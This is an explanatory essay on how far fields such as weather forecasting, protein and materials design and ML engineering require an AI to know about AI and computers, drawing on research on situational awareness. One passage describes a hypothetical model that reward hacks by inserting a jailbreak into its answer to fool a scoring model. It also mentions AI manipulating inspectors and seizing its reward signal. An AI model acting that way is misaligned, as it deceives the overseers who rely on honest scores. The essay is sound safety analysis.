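# Which economically valuable fields require an AI to model AI systems and computers, and which do not

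## What does it mean for a task to refer to the system that does it?

AI systems now do paid work in fields as different as meteorology and software engineering, and these fields vary in how much the worker has to know about machines like itself. The *self-reference* of a task is the degree to which doing it well requires knowledge of AI systems, or of computing environments like the one the worker runs in. A computing environment is everything a program runs within: the machine, its operating system, the network, the permissions, the tests and the tools. Some people hope for AI that is very useful yet knows little about its own situation, so they need to know which valuable work has low self-reference.

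The task of making a ten-day weather forecast refers very little to the system that does it. The forecaster estimates the current state of the atmosphere (temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at many points), calculates how that state will change, and reports where it will rain next Thursday. Doing this well takes physics, long records of past weather to learn patterns from, or both. It also takes a large computer, which somebody has to keep running. But apart from how fine a grid the computer can handle, hardly any fact about it helps to make the forecast right, because the weather doesn't depend on which machine does the calculations.

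An AI could forecast the weather without knowing that computers exist, but it could not train a language model that way. A language model is a neural network whose developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Whoever trains it chooses the network's design and the data, spreads the computation over many processors without running out of memory, checks that the error is falling, works out what went wrong when it stops, and tests the result. Usually, people then rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the model further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the worker is itself a language model, nearly everything it must know for this job is also true of it.

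### Knowing about a kind, and knowing that one belongs to it

The usual term for what an AI system knows about its own circumstances is *situational awareness*. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, credit the term to Ajeya Cotra and use it for a system's ability to identify which of its abstract knowledge applies to itself and the setting it runs in, and to act on that knowledge. Systems can have this skill to different degrees, and behavioural tests can measure it without settling whether machines are conscious. A system with a lot of it would know that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, which interface it uses to act on the world, and how its supervisors are likely to react to what it does.

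Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a stricter definition. A model is situationally aware if:

- it knows in technical detail how developers build, train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does;
- it can recognise which of those stages it is in at the moment, wherever the stages differ enough for anyone to tell;
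- its knowledge on both counts is *self-locating*, meaning that it knows these to be facts about itself.

The paper illustrates the self-locating condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be this Pitt. Similarly, a model might know how developers test models of its type and which answers score well, but never use this knowledge because it has not connected the type with itself.

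The idea comes from philosophical work on self-locating beliefs. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Egan and Titelbaum, 2022) defines these as beliefs about one's position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He already knew that some shopper was making a mess. Realising that he was that shopper taught him nothing new about the shop, but it made him stop and deal with the sack.

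In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues try to make the condition testable. A model "knows" a proposition if it answers yes to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. Its knowledge is self-locating if, whenever it knows that a particular output would earn the highest reward for an input, it gives that output when it receives that input. They are right to claim little for this definition, because it tests motive as well as knowledge. An amnesiac who had worked out that he was Brad Pitt but still refused the medicine would count as not knowing who he was.

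A system can also recognize that it is an AI while having very little knowledge of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 overview, describes a simple test in which a model is told to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. Passing requires no knowledge of how models are built. It may not show much self-knowledge either, since developers commonly train chat models to say that they are AIs, and the right answer could just reflect that training.

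Berglund and colleagues tested a separate question, whether models can act on facts they have only read about. They gave GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, models now several generations old, further training on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers every question in German. The training text contained no example of Pangolin doing so. With a single wording of each description, the models scored about zero. With 300 paraphrases of each, they began to answer in German when asked to respond as Pangolin, and larger models did better. They succeeded only partly when the prompt identified Pangolin indirectly, for instance by its maker. Because the prompt always told the model which chatbot to be, the results leave open how a model might find that out for itself.

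### What the task requires and what the worker knows

Human engineers train language models without being language models themselves. The job therefore requires detailed knowledge of language models but no self-locating knowledge, meaning knowledge that one is a language model. An AI that does the same job has information about systems of its own kind, and may or may not realize that it is one of them.

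The mismatch is reversed when a general-purpose model (one whose developers trained it on broad text and code and then put it to many uses) produces the ten-day forecast. The model has detailed information about AI development from the papers, web pages and program code in its training data, but the forecast requires none of it.

What a task requires is a separate question from what a system knows, though people often confuse the two. We could test whether a task requires a body of knowledge without examining any particular system, by taking that knowledge away from the worker and seeing whether the work gets worse. What a system knows depends on its training and on what it has worked out since. An AI that forecasts the weather may therefore still know about itself, and a chatbot's knowledge of AI doesn't show that its work requires that knowledge.

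Whether a task requires self-knowledge has to be a matter of degree, because self-knowledge can help a little with almost any task. Berglund and colleagues point out that it can help even with predicting the next token of a web page, a task seemingly about people and what they write. Suppose the developers removed from the training data any document that shares a run of 2,000 tokens with another. If the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, its next token must differ from the earlier document's. A model that had read the code for assembling its own training data could get this right the first time. The gain is tiny, and they concede that a model might learn the pattern from examples before it used the code. Text prediction therefore refers to the system that does it in this respect, but hardly requires that system to model itself.

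Ngo and colleagues list some more ordinary benefits. A model's stated confidence can better match its accuracy if it can assess what it knows, and it can choose better between plans if it can assess which ones it could carry out. These benefits apply in every field, including weather forecasting, but can require very little self-knowledge. A forecasting model can use a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes to learn how often it rained when it gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, without any information about being a neural network.

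*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence on situational awareness in present systems as conflicted. Three of the studies it covers report that models can describe their training or recognise a test. The reviewers object that a model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it, and may describe itself in stock phrases it has learned. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models could predict their own operating settings, such as the one that controls how random their output is, but predicted another system's settings just as well. This looks more like general knowledge of such systems than self-knowledge, although general knowledge is most of what a system would need for planning.

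In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) doubt that a system's knowledge will stay limited for long to what its tasks require. They argue that rules of inference are the same for every subject, so training that makes a model reason better about medicine also makes it reason better about itself. Their theorem is that if a system already holds some premises about itself, improving its reasoning about external matters does not lower its situational awareness, and raises it once the improvement is large enough.

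The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a model holds premises about itself that better reasoning can act on. A specialised model trained only on atmospheric states presumably holds none, so the theorem does not apply to it. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose model, though less certain than its formal presentation suggests. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons that RLHF makes systems conform to human preferences, that its own outputs conform, and that it has therefore probably been through RLHF. The step is labelled *modus ponens*, but it runs the conditional backwards and is a guess at the best explanation. A model that is good at such guesses will still often be right.

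### Doing without models of people

People became interested in sorting tasks by what they force an AI to model because they worried about AI systems that model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observed that most practical work on AI safety had the machine learn what humans want or approve of, and they called for more work on systems that work without modeling humans.

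Their main reason was that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city and people inspect the plans. If the AI has no model of people, a plan that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good plan. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI fitted it to the inspectors, so their inspection is no longer independent. They also feared mistakes in building the AI. A system that accidentally pursues the reverse of its goal is less frightening if the goal was solving puzzles than if it was satisfying human preferences, and a system that understands people well is already close to one that manipulates them.

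Keeping a system ignorant of people is difficult in two ways. It is hard to specify what you want from a system that has no idea what people want, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The second problem would also arise in keeping a system ignorant of computers, because a time limit or a file format reveals something about them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns this idea into a concrete proposal called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a network, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox, the closed setting in which it works. Without a model of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick anyone.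 Hubinger thought such a system's work might be worth a great deal, but warned that a model reasoning only about its sandbox could still build other models that reason about things outside it. He also noted that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people.

Both proposals were chiefly about keeping out models of humans. Self-reference concerns models of AI and computers, and a task can require one kind of model without much of the other. Writing advertisements requires a good understanding of people and almost no knowledge of operating systems, while designing a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, requires nearly the opposite. Computer science is a STEM field, so a model trained on abstract engineering problems might learn a great deal about processors, networks and even neural networks while knowing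 nothing about human psychology. Hubinger's rule against thinking about anything outside the sandbox comes closer to excluding self-reference, since the hardware that runs the sandbox is outside it. But that rule depends on inspecting the model's thoughts, and choosing which subjects the model learns does not enforce it.

Ranking tasks by how much they refer to the system doing them rests on the hope that an AI that cannot represent its own constraints cannot plan around them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) partly share this hope in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no built-in situational awareness, and they argue that a system would need a strong grasp of computing and machine learning to foresee that seizing control of its own reward signal would benefit it. Sahoo and colleagues dispute that a capable general reasoner can stay ignorant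 of these things, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situational awareness may grow as AI systems improve, even if no one tries to increase it.

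## How can fields of work be ranked by how much of this they require?

No published ranking of fields by self-reference seems to exist, so the scale and measure below were made for this comparison. Both start from single tasks, because some tasks in a field may refer to computers while others don't.

### Three ways a task can refer to its worker

A task refers to its worker *by subject* if it is about computers or AI. For example, finding out why a payroll program pays one employee twice requires an understanding of programs, even if the worker works through the code on paper.

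A task refers to its worker *by workplace* if the worker does it through a computer whose limits matter. For example, an *agent*, a language model that works in steps by calling tools, might have to find an obscure fact about a footballer with a limited number of web searches. The subject has nothing to do with computers, but the agent will probably search better if it knows how many searches it has left.

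*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much better agents do when they are told how much of their tool allowance remains. The agents could use a search tool and a page-reading tool up to 100 times each, and some also got a running tally of what they had used and what was left. The tally raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of research questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent on one set. Without the tally, it made about 14 searches per question on average and often stopped with most of its allowance unused. Some of the gains are no larger than the reported margins of error. The tally also came with advice on how to search at each level of remaining allowance, so some of the improvement may be due to the advice.

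An agent can also be good at a job without being good at judging how much of its budget the job will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35.

A task refers to its worker *by feedback* if the worker can model the process that scores its result, or the process that the result in turn affects. Berglund and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has read about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into breaking its rules, and about safety tests in which one model scores another's answers. When it takes such a test, it puts a jailbreak in its answer, and the scoring model gives it a high mark. This is *reward hacking*,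 scoring well by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing the intended task. It could happen even if the test question were about gardening, so feedback can bring self-reference into any field where a program marks the work.

This concern is similar to the one about the transit planner that can predict what its inspectors like, except that a program does the inspecting. A model's results can also change what it has to predict, even when nothing scores them. For example, a model that gives directions to most of the cars in a city has to predict traffic that its own advice creates.

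These routes differ in the kind of knowledge they require. Fixing the payroll program requires a lot of knowledge about computers but no self-locating knowledge. The searching agent needs only one number, but it has to know that the number describes its own searches.

### A scale from 0 to 4

The scale ranks tasks by how closely the knowledge they require relates to the worker's own situation. The worker is assumed to be a language model running on an ordinary computer.

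| Step | What the worker must reason about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No computer or AI in the problem, the data or the actions | Judging from temperature and humidity whether a road will freeze tonight |
| 1 | A fixed tool whose interface suffices | Entering the loads on a bridge into a program and reading off the stresses |
| 2 | Programs in general | Showing that a sorting program always finishes |
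| 3 | Computing environments like its own, with their permissions, networks and tests | Finding out why a program runs on one machine and fails on another |
| 4 | AI systems of its own kind | Choosing the text on which to train a language model |

The first part of Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness is detailed knowledge of how developers build and test models like oneself. Step 4 corresponds to this part and doesn't include knowing that one is such a model.

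The order is imperfect. An agent that rations its searches has to reason about its own environment, which is step 3, but it could do so without the understanding of programs that step 2 requires. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) would object to any single scale like this one. Their paper, *Just aware enough*, proposes separate ratings for a system's awareness of space, time, its own physical state, its own processing and the actions open to it. It notes that researchers on disorders of consciousness have increasingly stopped placing patients' states on one scale. A single scale does lose information, but ranking fields requires one at some point. Giving the route along with the step recovers some of that information, so the payroll bug is a 2 by subject and the rationed search is a 3 by workplace.

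### The removal test

A task's step gives the kind of knowledge it involves but not how much that knowledge matters. Taking the knowledge away and comparing the scores puts a number on that:

> D(T) = best score on task T with full knowledge − best score on T with knowledge of AI and computing removed, other resources equal

Equal resources means the same computing power, amount of training text and tools. A forecaster who knows nothing about computers is still allowed to run a simulation program that somebody else wrote. If the test also took away the program, it would measure how much the program helps.

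Comparing systems that know more with systems that know less would be easier, but it would not show how much a field requires that knowledge. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) conclude in their review, *AI Awareness*, that more aware AI agents tend to behave more intelligently. If training a better model usually increases both awareness and intelligence, we would expect this correlation whether or not awareness contributes to intelligent behavior.

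A 2026 study by Lee and others, as reported by Meertens and colleagues, ran a test of this form on a swarm of robots doing a logistics task. The study varied whether the robots had rough or exact information about where the boxes were, and whether they could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots did not work most efficiently when they had the most information of both kinds. D can therefore be negative in practice, even though a perfect worker could ignore unhelpful information.

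The test can also place a task on the scale. An evaluator first removes knowledge of AI systems, then also knowledge of computing environments, then of programs, and finally of how to use tools. The task belongs at the first step that causes more than a negligible loss.

Some self-reference comes from the method and would disappear with a different one. The *unavoidable* self-reference of a task is the smallest D over all ways of doing it:

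> U(T) = the smallest value of D(T) over all acceptable methods

A method should count as "acceptable" only if it does the task nearly as well as the best one available. Without this requirement, D would be zero for every task, because a worker who answers by tossing a coin does equally badly with and without knowledge of computers.

The score must also be one the worker can't game. If a program marks the work and the worker knows how to fool it, removing that knowledge lowers the score but may improve the work. D would then be large even though the task doesn't require the knowledge. Testers would have to judge the results independently, for instance by comparing a rain forecast with the weather that followed.

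### From tasks to fields

To get from tasks to a field, weight each task by its value. The *low-end share* is the part of the field's value that comes from tasks below some threshold:

> low-end share = value of tasks with D below the threshold ÷ value of all tasks

Using U in place of D gives the share that would be at the low end if everyone chose their methods to avoid self-reference.

Imagine an office that issues flood warnings. All the numbers here are invented.

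| Task | Value per year | Score with the knowledge | Score without it | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict river levels from rainfall | £5 million | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Run flood simulations on a shared computer | £3 million | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Train a neural network to replace the simulations | £2 million | 70 | 25 | 45 |

At a threshold of 5 points, only the river forecasts count, so the low-end share is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent. At 20 points, the simulations count too and the share is 80 per cent. At 50 points, the share is 100 per cent, which is absurd for an office that trains neural networks.

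The simulations have a D of 12 because the worker has to guess how long each job will run and what the computer will do if a job runs over. Suppose the office installs a scheduling program that handles this, and the scores become 79 with the knowledge and 76 without it. D falls to 3, so at least 9 of the 12 points came from the method. The low-end share at a threshold of 5 rises to 80 per cent, although the office produces the same simulations as before.

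No calculation gives the right threshold, because it depends on how much worse the work could get before customers preferred to pay for an AI that knows about computers. That point will differ between a flood warning and a first draft of a report. Scores on different tasks are also hard to compare, since a ten-point difference may be serious on one test and negligible on another. Any estimate for a real field should therefore give the share at several thresholds.

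### Where the method is weak

Real fields mix different kinds of tasks, and their boundaries depend partly on how the work is counted. If the flood office bought its neural network from another company, its low-end share at a threshold of 20 would rise from 80 to 100 per cent, even though somebody would still be training the network. The formula also adds up the tasks' values as if each task would be worth the same without the others. If the river forecasts are useless unless somebody keeps the computers running, an AI that can do only the forecasts will not earn the full £5 million. Real value figures are also less detailed than this, since pay statistics usually cover whole occupations.

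It is also unclear where knowledge of AI and computing ends. Linear algebra is part of both machine learning and physics, so a test that removed it would make weather forecasting appear to depend on knowledge of AI. Developers can remove a subject from the training data by *data filtering*, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with knowledge related to biological threats. Training a finished model to forget the subject may not be an adequate substitute, because such training can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

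Even filtering the training data separates AI from other subjects only imperfectly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, found that models can learn a skill from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. An article on protein design, for example, may explain in one paragraph how its neural network was built, so filtering whole articles would either remove the biology or leave in some information about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.30 per cent of their main training data, but the remaining data still contained basic knowledge of AI.

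Digitized copies of old books can contain traces of computers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They filtered their own collection of pre-1914 books for such traces and concluded that removing all of them remains difficult.

The most serious weakness is that hardly anyone has measured D. For programming, the closest measurement may be in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026). *Introducing talkie* compares models trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, with modern models of the same design trained on web text. Both kinds were tested on Python problems, with some example programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly as training computation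 increased. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

This gap isn't D, because the modern models had read everything else people wrote in the following ninety years as well as Python code. The old text was also full of scanning errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

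Removing too much will usually exaggerate the loss, so a small gap is more informative than a large one, which proves little. The largest old-text model did about as well as its modern counterpart on basic language understanding and numeracy, which suggests that neither depends much on knowledge of computers. Leakage weakens this inference a little, because the old-text model could also reproduce some details of the Second World War and may have learned other things its training text was meant to exclude.

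### The expected order

Based on the definitions alone, the six fields should rank in this order, from least self-reference to most: weather modelling, protein and materials design, pure mathematics, software engineering, cybersecurity, and machine-learning engineering. This ranking is a hypothesis to test. The first three should sit mostly at steps 0 and 1 and may be too close to rank. Mathematics is placed highest of the three because some of it is about computation and a mathematician may need to work with a *proof checker*, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. Software engineering should spread over steps 2 and 3, cybersecurity should sit mainly at 3, and machine-learning engineering should reach 4 when the worker is itself a language model.

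The widest gap should fall between mathematics and software engineering. The hypothesis would be doubtful if removing an AI's knowledge of computing made its forecasts or proofs much worse, even with good tools. It would also be doubtful if most paid programming needed only a general understanding of programs and a fixed set of tools, because much of software engineering would then rank closer to mathematics than to cybersecurity.

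## Do weather, protein and materials models need to know about computers or AI?

Some of the most accurate weather forecasts now come from neural networks trained almost entirely on records of past weather. These networks are a good place to start checking the expected order because they provide an unintended removal test. They were built without any knowledge of AI or computing, and anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather that followed.

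### From today's weather to next week's

WeatherNext 3, which Google released in August 2026, is one of the newest of these networks. It starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, produces the analysis by combining a very large number of observations with a physics simulation. The analysis is a grid of numbers that gives the temperature, humidity, wind and height of each of 13 levels, from near the ground to the stratosphere, at points about 25 kilometres apart. For the surface, it adds air pressure, cloud cover and sea temperature.

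The network takes in two analyses six hours apart and the twelve latest hourly satellite images. It also receives the time of year, the local time of day, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, and maps of land, sea and the height of the ground. From these it predicts the weather over the next six hours. It then treats its own prediction as input and predicts the six hours after that. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast:

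> p(next 15 days | now) = p(w₁ | w₀, w₋₁) × p(w₂ | w₁, w₀) × … × p(w₆₀ | w₅₉, w₅₈)

Here w₁ is the weather in the first six-hour window of the forecast, w₀ and w₋₁ are the weather in the two windows before it, and each factor is the probability of the weather in one window given the weather in the previous two. The network learned this step from examples, without being given the equations of air flow. Because the future is uncertain, it makes the whole forecast 64 times with different random noise. If it rains in 16 of the 64 runs, the forecast chance of rain is 25 per cent.

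During training, the developers adjusted the network to reduce an error called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

> CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that a quantity such as temperature will be at most z. The observed value is y, and the bracket equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. A forecast that gives a single value scores its distance from the observed value, so forecasting 20 degrees on an 18-degree day scores 2. A forecast that spreads its probability around the observed value can do better than a single value that misses. Rasp and colleagues trained one version on weather from 1959 to 2023 and scored it on 2024. They also kept 5 per cent of the land weather stations out of training, to test whether the network could predict temperatures at places it had no readings from.

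None of these variables represents the forecasting model itself. Google's list of outputs includes wind at turbine height and humidity in the stratosphere, but nothing about the processors, the operating system or the network. The closest thing to a fact about the model's own situation is that its data arrive late. At 14:00 the latest satellite image is from 13:00, but the latest analysis is from 06:00. The engineers had to understand this delay to compensate for it, but the network only receives the inputs they chose, which are ECMWF's two-hour forecast for 08:00 and the satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00.

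### How good the forecasts are

ECMWF runs its own neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics model. The version that makes a single forecast went into service in February 2025, and the version that makes many forecasts at once followed in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physics model's. Its rain forecasts are as good as those the physics model makes half a day to a day later. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026, has wave-height errors about 10 per cent smaller than the physics model's.

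WeatherNext 3 does better still in Google's own tests. At weather stations not used in its training, its short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, its forecasts of conditions above the surface were about 10 per cent better than those of the second version of AIFS for the first week ahead. Six weeks is a short period, and an outside group should repeat the comparison, but the lead over the physics-based ensemble is large enough that it is probably real.

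National services have adopted similar systems. The American weather agency NOAA put its AI models into operation in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA's AI ensemble extended useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours beyond those of the existing physics ensemble, and that a combination of the two beat either alone. The German weather service has run its AI model, AICON, since September 2025 and released the data in March 2026, according to weather.us.

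Hurricane forecasts allow a comparison between AI and human experts. The *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms in 2025 slightly better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts were better than the models at anticipating rapid strengthening. By September 2026, the DeepMind model had again predicted tracks more accurately than the official forecasts, across both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, the conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How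 AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The Hurricane Center had already shaped its official forecast to follow the AI model.

Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather, which might be hard for a network that learned from the past. A 2026 study by Zhang and others found that AI models underestimate how often records fall and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that such studies compared different kinds of forecast. Many earlier networks were trained to minimise squared error and gave a single number. If there is a 90 per cent chance of 30 degrees and a 10 per cent chance of 40, the number that minimises the expected squared error is 31, which is 9 degrees too low on the day it reaches 40. A single run of a physics model instead simulates one possible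 outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 40.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared networks that give probabilities with ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the record temperatures were higher than any of the physics ensemble's simulations had predicted. For WeatherNext 2, the predecessor of WeatherNext 3, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, closing much of the gap, but the networks still scored better on measures that also penalise false alarms. The comparison covers one year and one kind of extreme, so it doesn't show that the networks can forecast record winds.

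Whether AI or physics models appear better at forecasting extreme weather can depend on how they are scored. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI models that give single-value forecasts. ECMWF's physics model tended to win when the test counted only the occasions when a record was broken, and the AI models generally won when it also counted false alarms. The first kind of test doesn't penalise false alarms, so a forecaster could do well on it by predicting 40 degrees every day.

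This matters for self-reference because it shows that a scoring rule can shape a system that has no representation of the rule. The networks that give 31 degrees do so because training rewarded that answer. WeatherNext 3 shows a similar effect. One of its rain outputs was trained on NASA's IMERG satellite product. That output does better than the model's other rain output when measured against IMERG, but worse when measured against American ground radar. Human testers can catch this by checking the model against data that wasn't used in training. The model's error is up to 60 per cent lower than that of previous models when measured against IMERG, but only about 10 per cent lower when measured against rain gauges. The gauge figure is the better guide to how much forecasts of rain on the ground have improved.

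For the central task of weather forecasting, D is probably close to zero. The best forecasts come from systems without knowledge of AI or computing, and nobody has shown that adding such knowledge would improve them. The combination that beat NOAA's AI ensemble added physics. The human forecasters kept a lead only in predicting rapid strengthening, perhaps partly because they knew how the models tend to go wrong.

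### Broad knowledge without text

A model can also cover many subjects without learning about computers. Polymathic AI, a research initiative supported by the Simons Foundation, builds models for several sciences at once and trains them on physical data instead of text. Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* describes two models that Polymathic AI released in 2025. Walrus, trained on 15 terabytes of simulations, predicts how fluids and similar systems move, from merging stars to spreading bacterial colonies. AION-1, trained on telescope images and the spectra of stars, can estimate a galaxy's distance and mass.

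Shirley Ho, who leads the initiative, argues that what a model learns in one science helps it in another. She reports in *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) that training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations made a model better at aerodynamics and astrophysics. If this continues to work, a developer could get some of the breadth of a general-purpose model without training on the text that teaches such a model about AI. These systems are closer to Hubinger's STEM AI than any chatbot is, but so far they mostly predict and classify, whereas a STEM AI would have to reason through problems.

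Ho's own plans would reintroduce some knowledge of machines. She wants the models to be told how each instrument works and how scientists calibrated it, because a telescope image means little without those details. A modern instrument is partly a computer, so the details may include sampling rates, file formats and processing software. They would teach a model something about measuring equipment but very little about neural networks. She also proposes that AI systems eventually search the scientific literature and help choose which data to train on. Choosing an AI's training data is step 4 work, even if the data are about stars.

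### Designing a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it binds to. A common design task is to find a new protein that binds to a given target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) added random noise to known protein structures and trained a network to remove it. To design a new protein, the network starts with a random cloud of points beside the target and removes noise step by step until the cloud becomes a plausible protein backbone.

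A second network generates amino acid sequences that should fold into that backbone. A third, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shape from the amino acids alone, and the researchers discard candidates whose predicted shape differs from the intended one. They then make the remaining proteins in the laboratory and measure whether they bind. The networks' inputs and outputs are atom positions and amino acid sequences, and again none of them describes a computer. Even protein "language models" such as ESM, which resemble chatbots in their design, process amino acids instead of words.

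Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 per cent of them bound. They put the success rate of the earlier physics-based method at roughly a hundredth of that. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) reported an average success rate of 46 per cent for a method called BindCraft, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent by target. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the targets and the tests for binding differed.

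A designed protein that binds its target is still far from being a cure. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle, but its designers had used physics-based software, before the newer networks arrived. Designing small-molecule drugs is a related problem. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested one such drug, rentosertib, in 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs. AI systems had helped choose both the drug's target and its structure. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, and patients on placebo 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial is needed. The work after design (toxicity tests, manufacturing, recruiting patients) takes years and depends far more on biology and people than on computers.

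BindCraft improves a protein design by changing its amino acids until AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence that it will bind. A sequence can score well with AlphaFold 2 and still not fold properly in a cell, so the researchers have another network redo much of the sequence and check the result with a physics-based score. Laboratory tests then show whether the design works, whatever AlphaFold 2 predicted. Anyone who builds such a process needs to understand how neural networks can be fooled, but the networks inside it don't.

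### Designing a material

For a crystal, the input is a list of elements and their positions in a small cell that repeats in every direction. The main output is an energy, which tells researchers whether the crystal should be stable:

> distance from stability = energy of the candidate − lowest energy of any mix of competing materials with the same composition

If the result is above zero, the candidate could release energy by breaking up into the competing materials. A large positive value is a bad sign, but a small one doesn't rule the candidate out. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite and still lasts. Researchers usually check the network's best candidates with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and then try to make some of them.

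*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to find 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable against the materials known at the time. About 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. In a 2024 commentary, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the proposed compounds were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

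A second dispute concerned a *self-driving laboratory*, in which robots do experiments and software decides what to try next. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements of the product. One program identifies the product from the X-rays, and another suggests a new recipe if the yield is poor. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of 58 target materials, which they described as new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each kind of atom has its own positions.

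Both disputes weaken the claim that AI is already producing many useful materials, and neither of the two original papers describes a material being manufactured. But the disputes do little to weaken the claim that the work has low self-reference. The critics knew chemistry that the automated systems missed, such as how atoms mix in a crystal, and an AI would still have needed that knowledge even if it understood its own neural network in detail.

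### When the forecast changes the outcome

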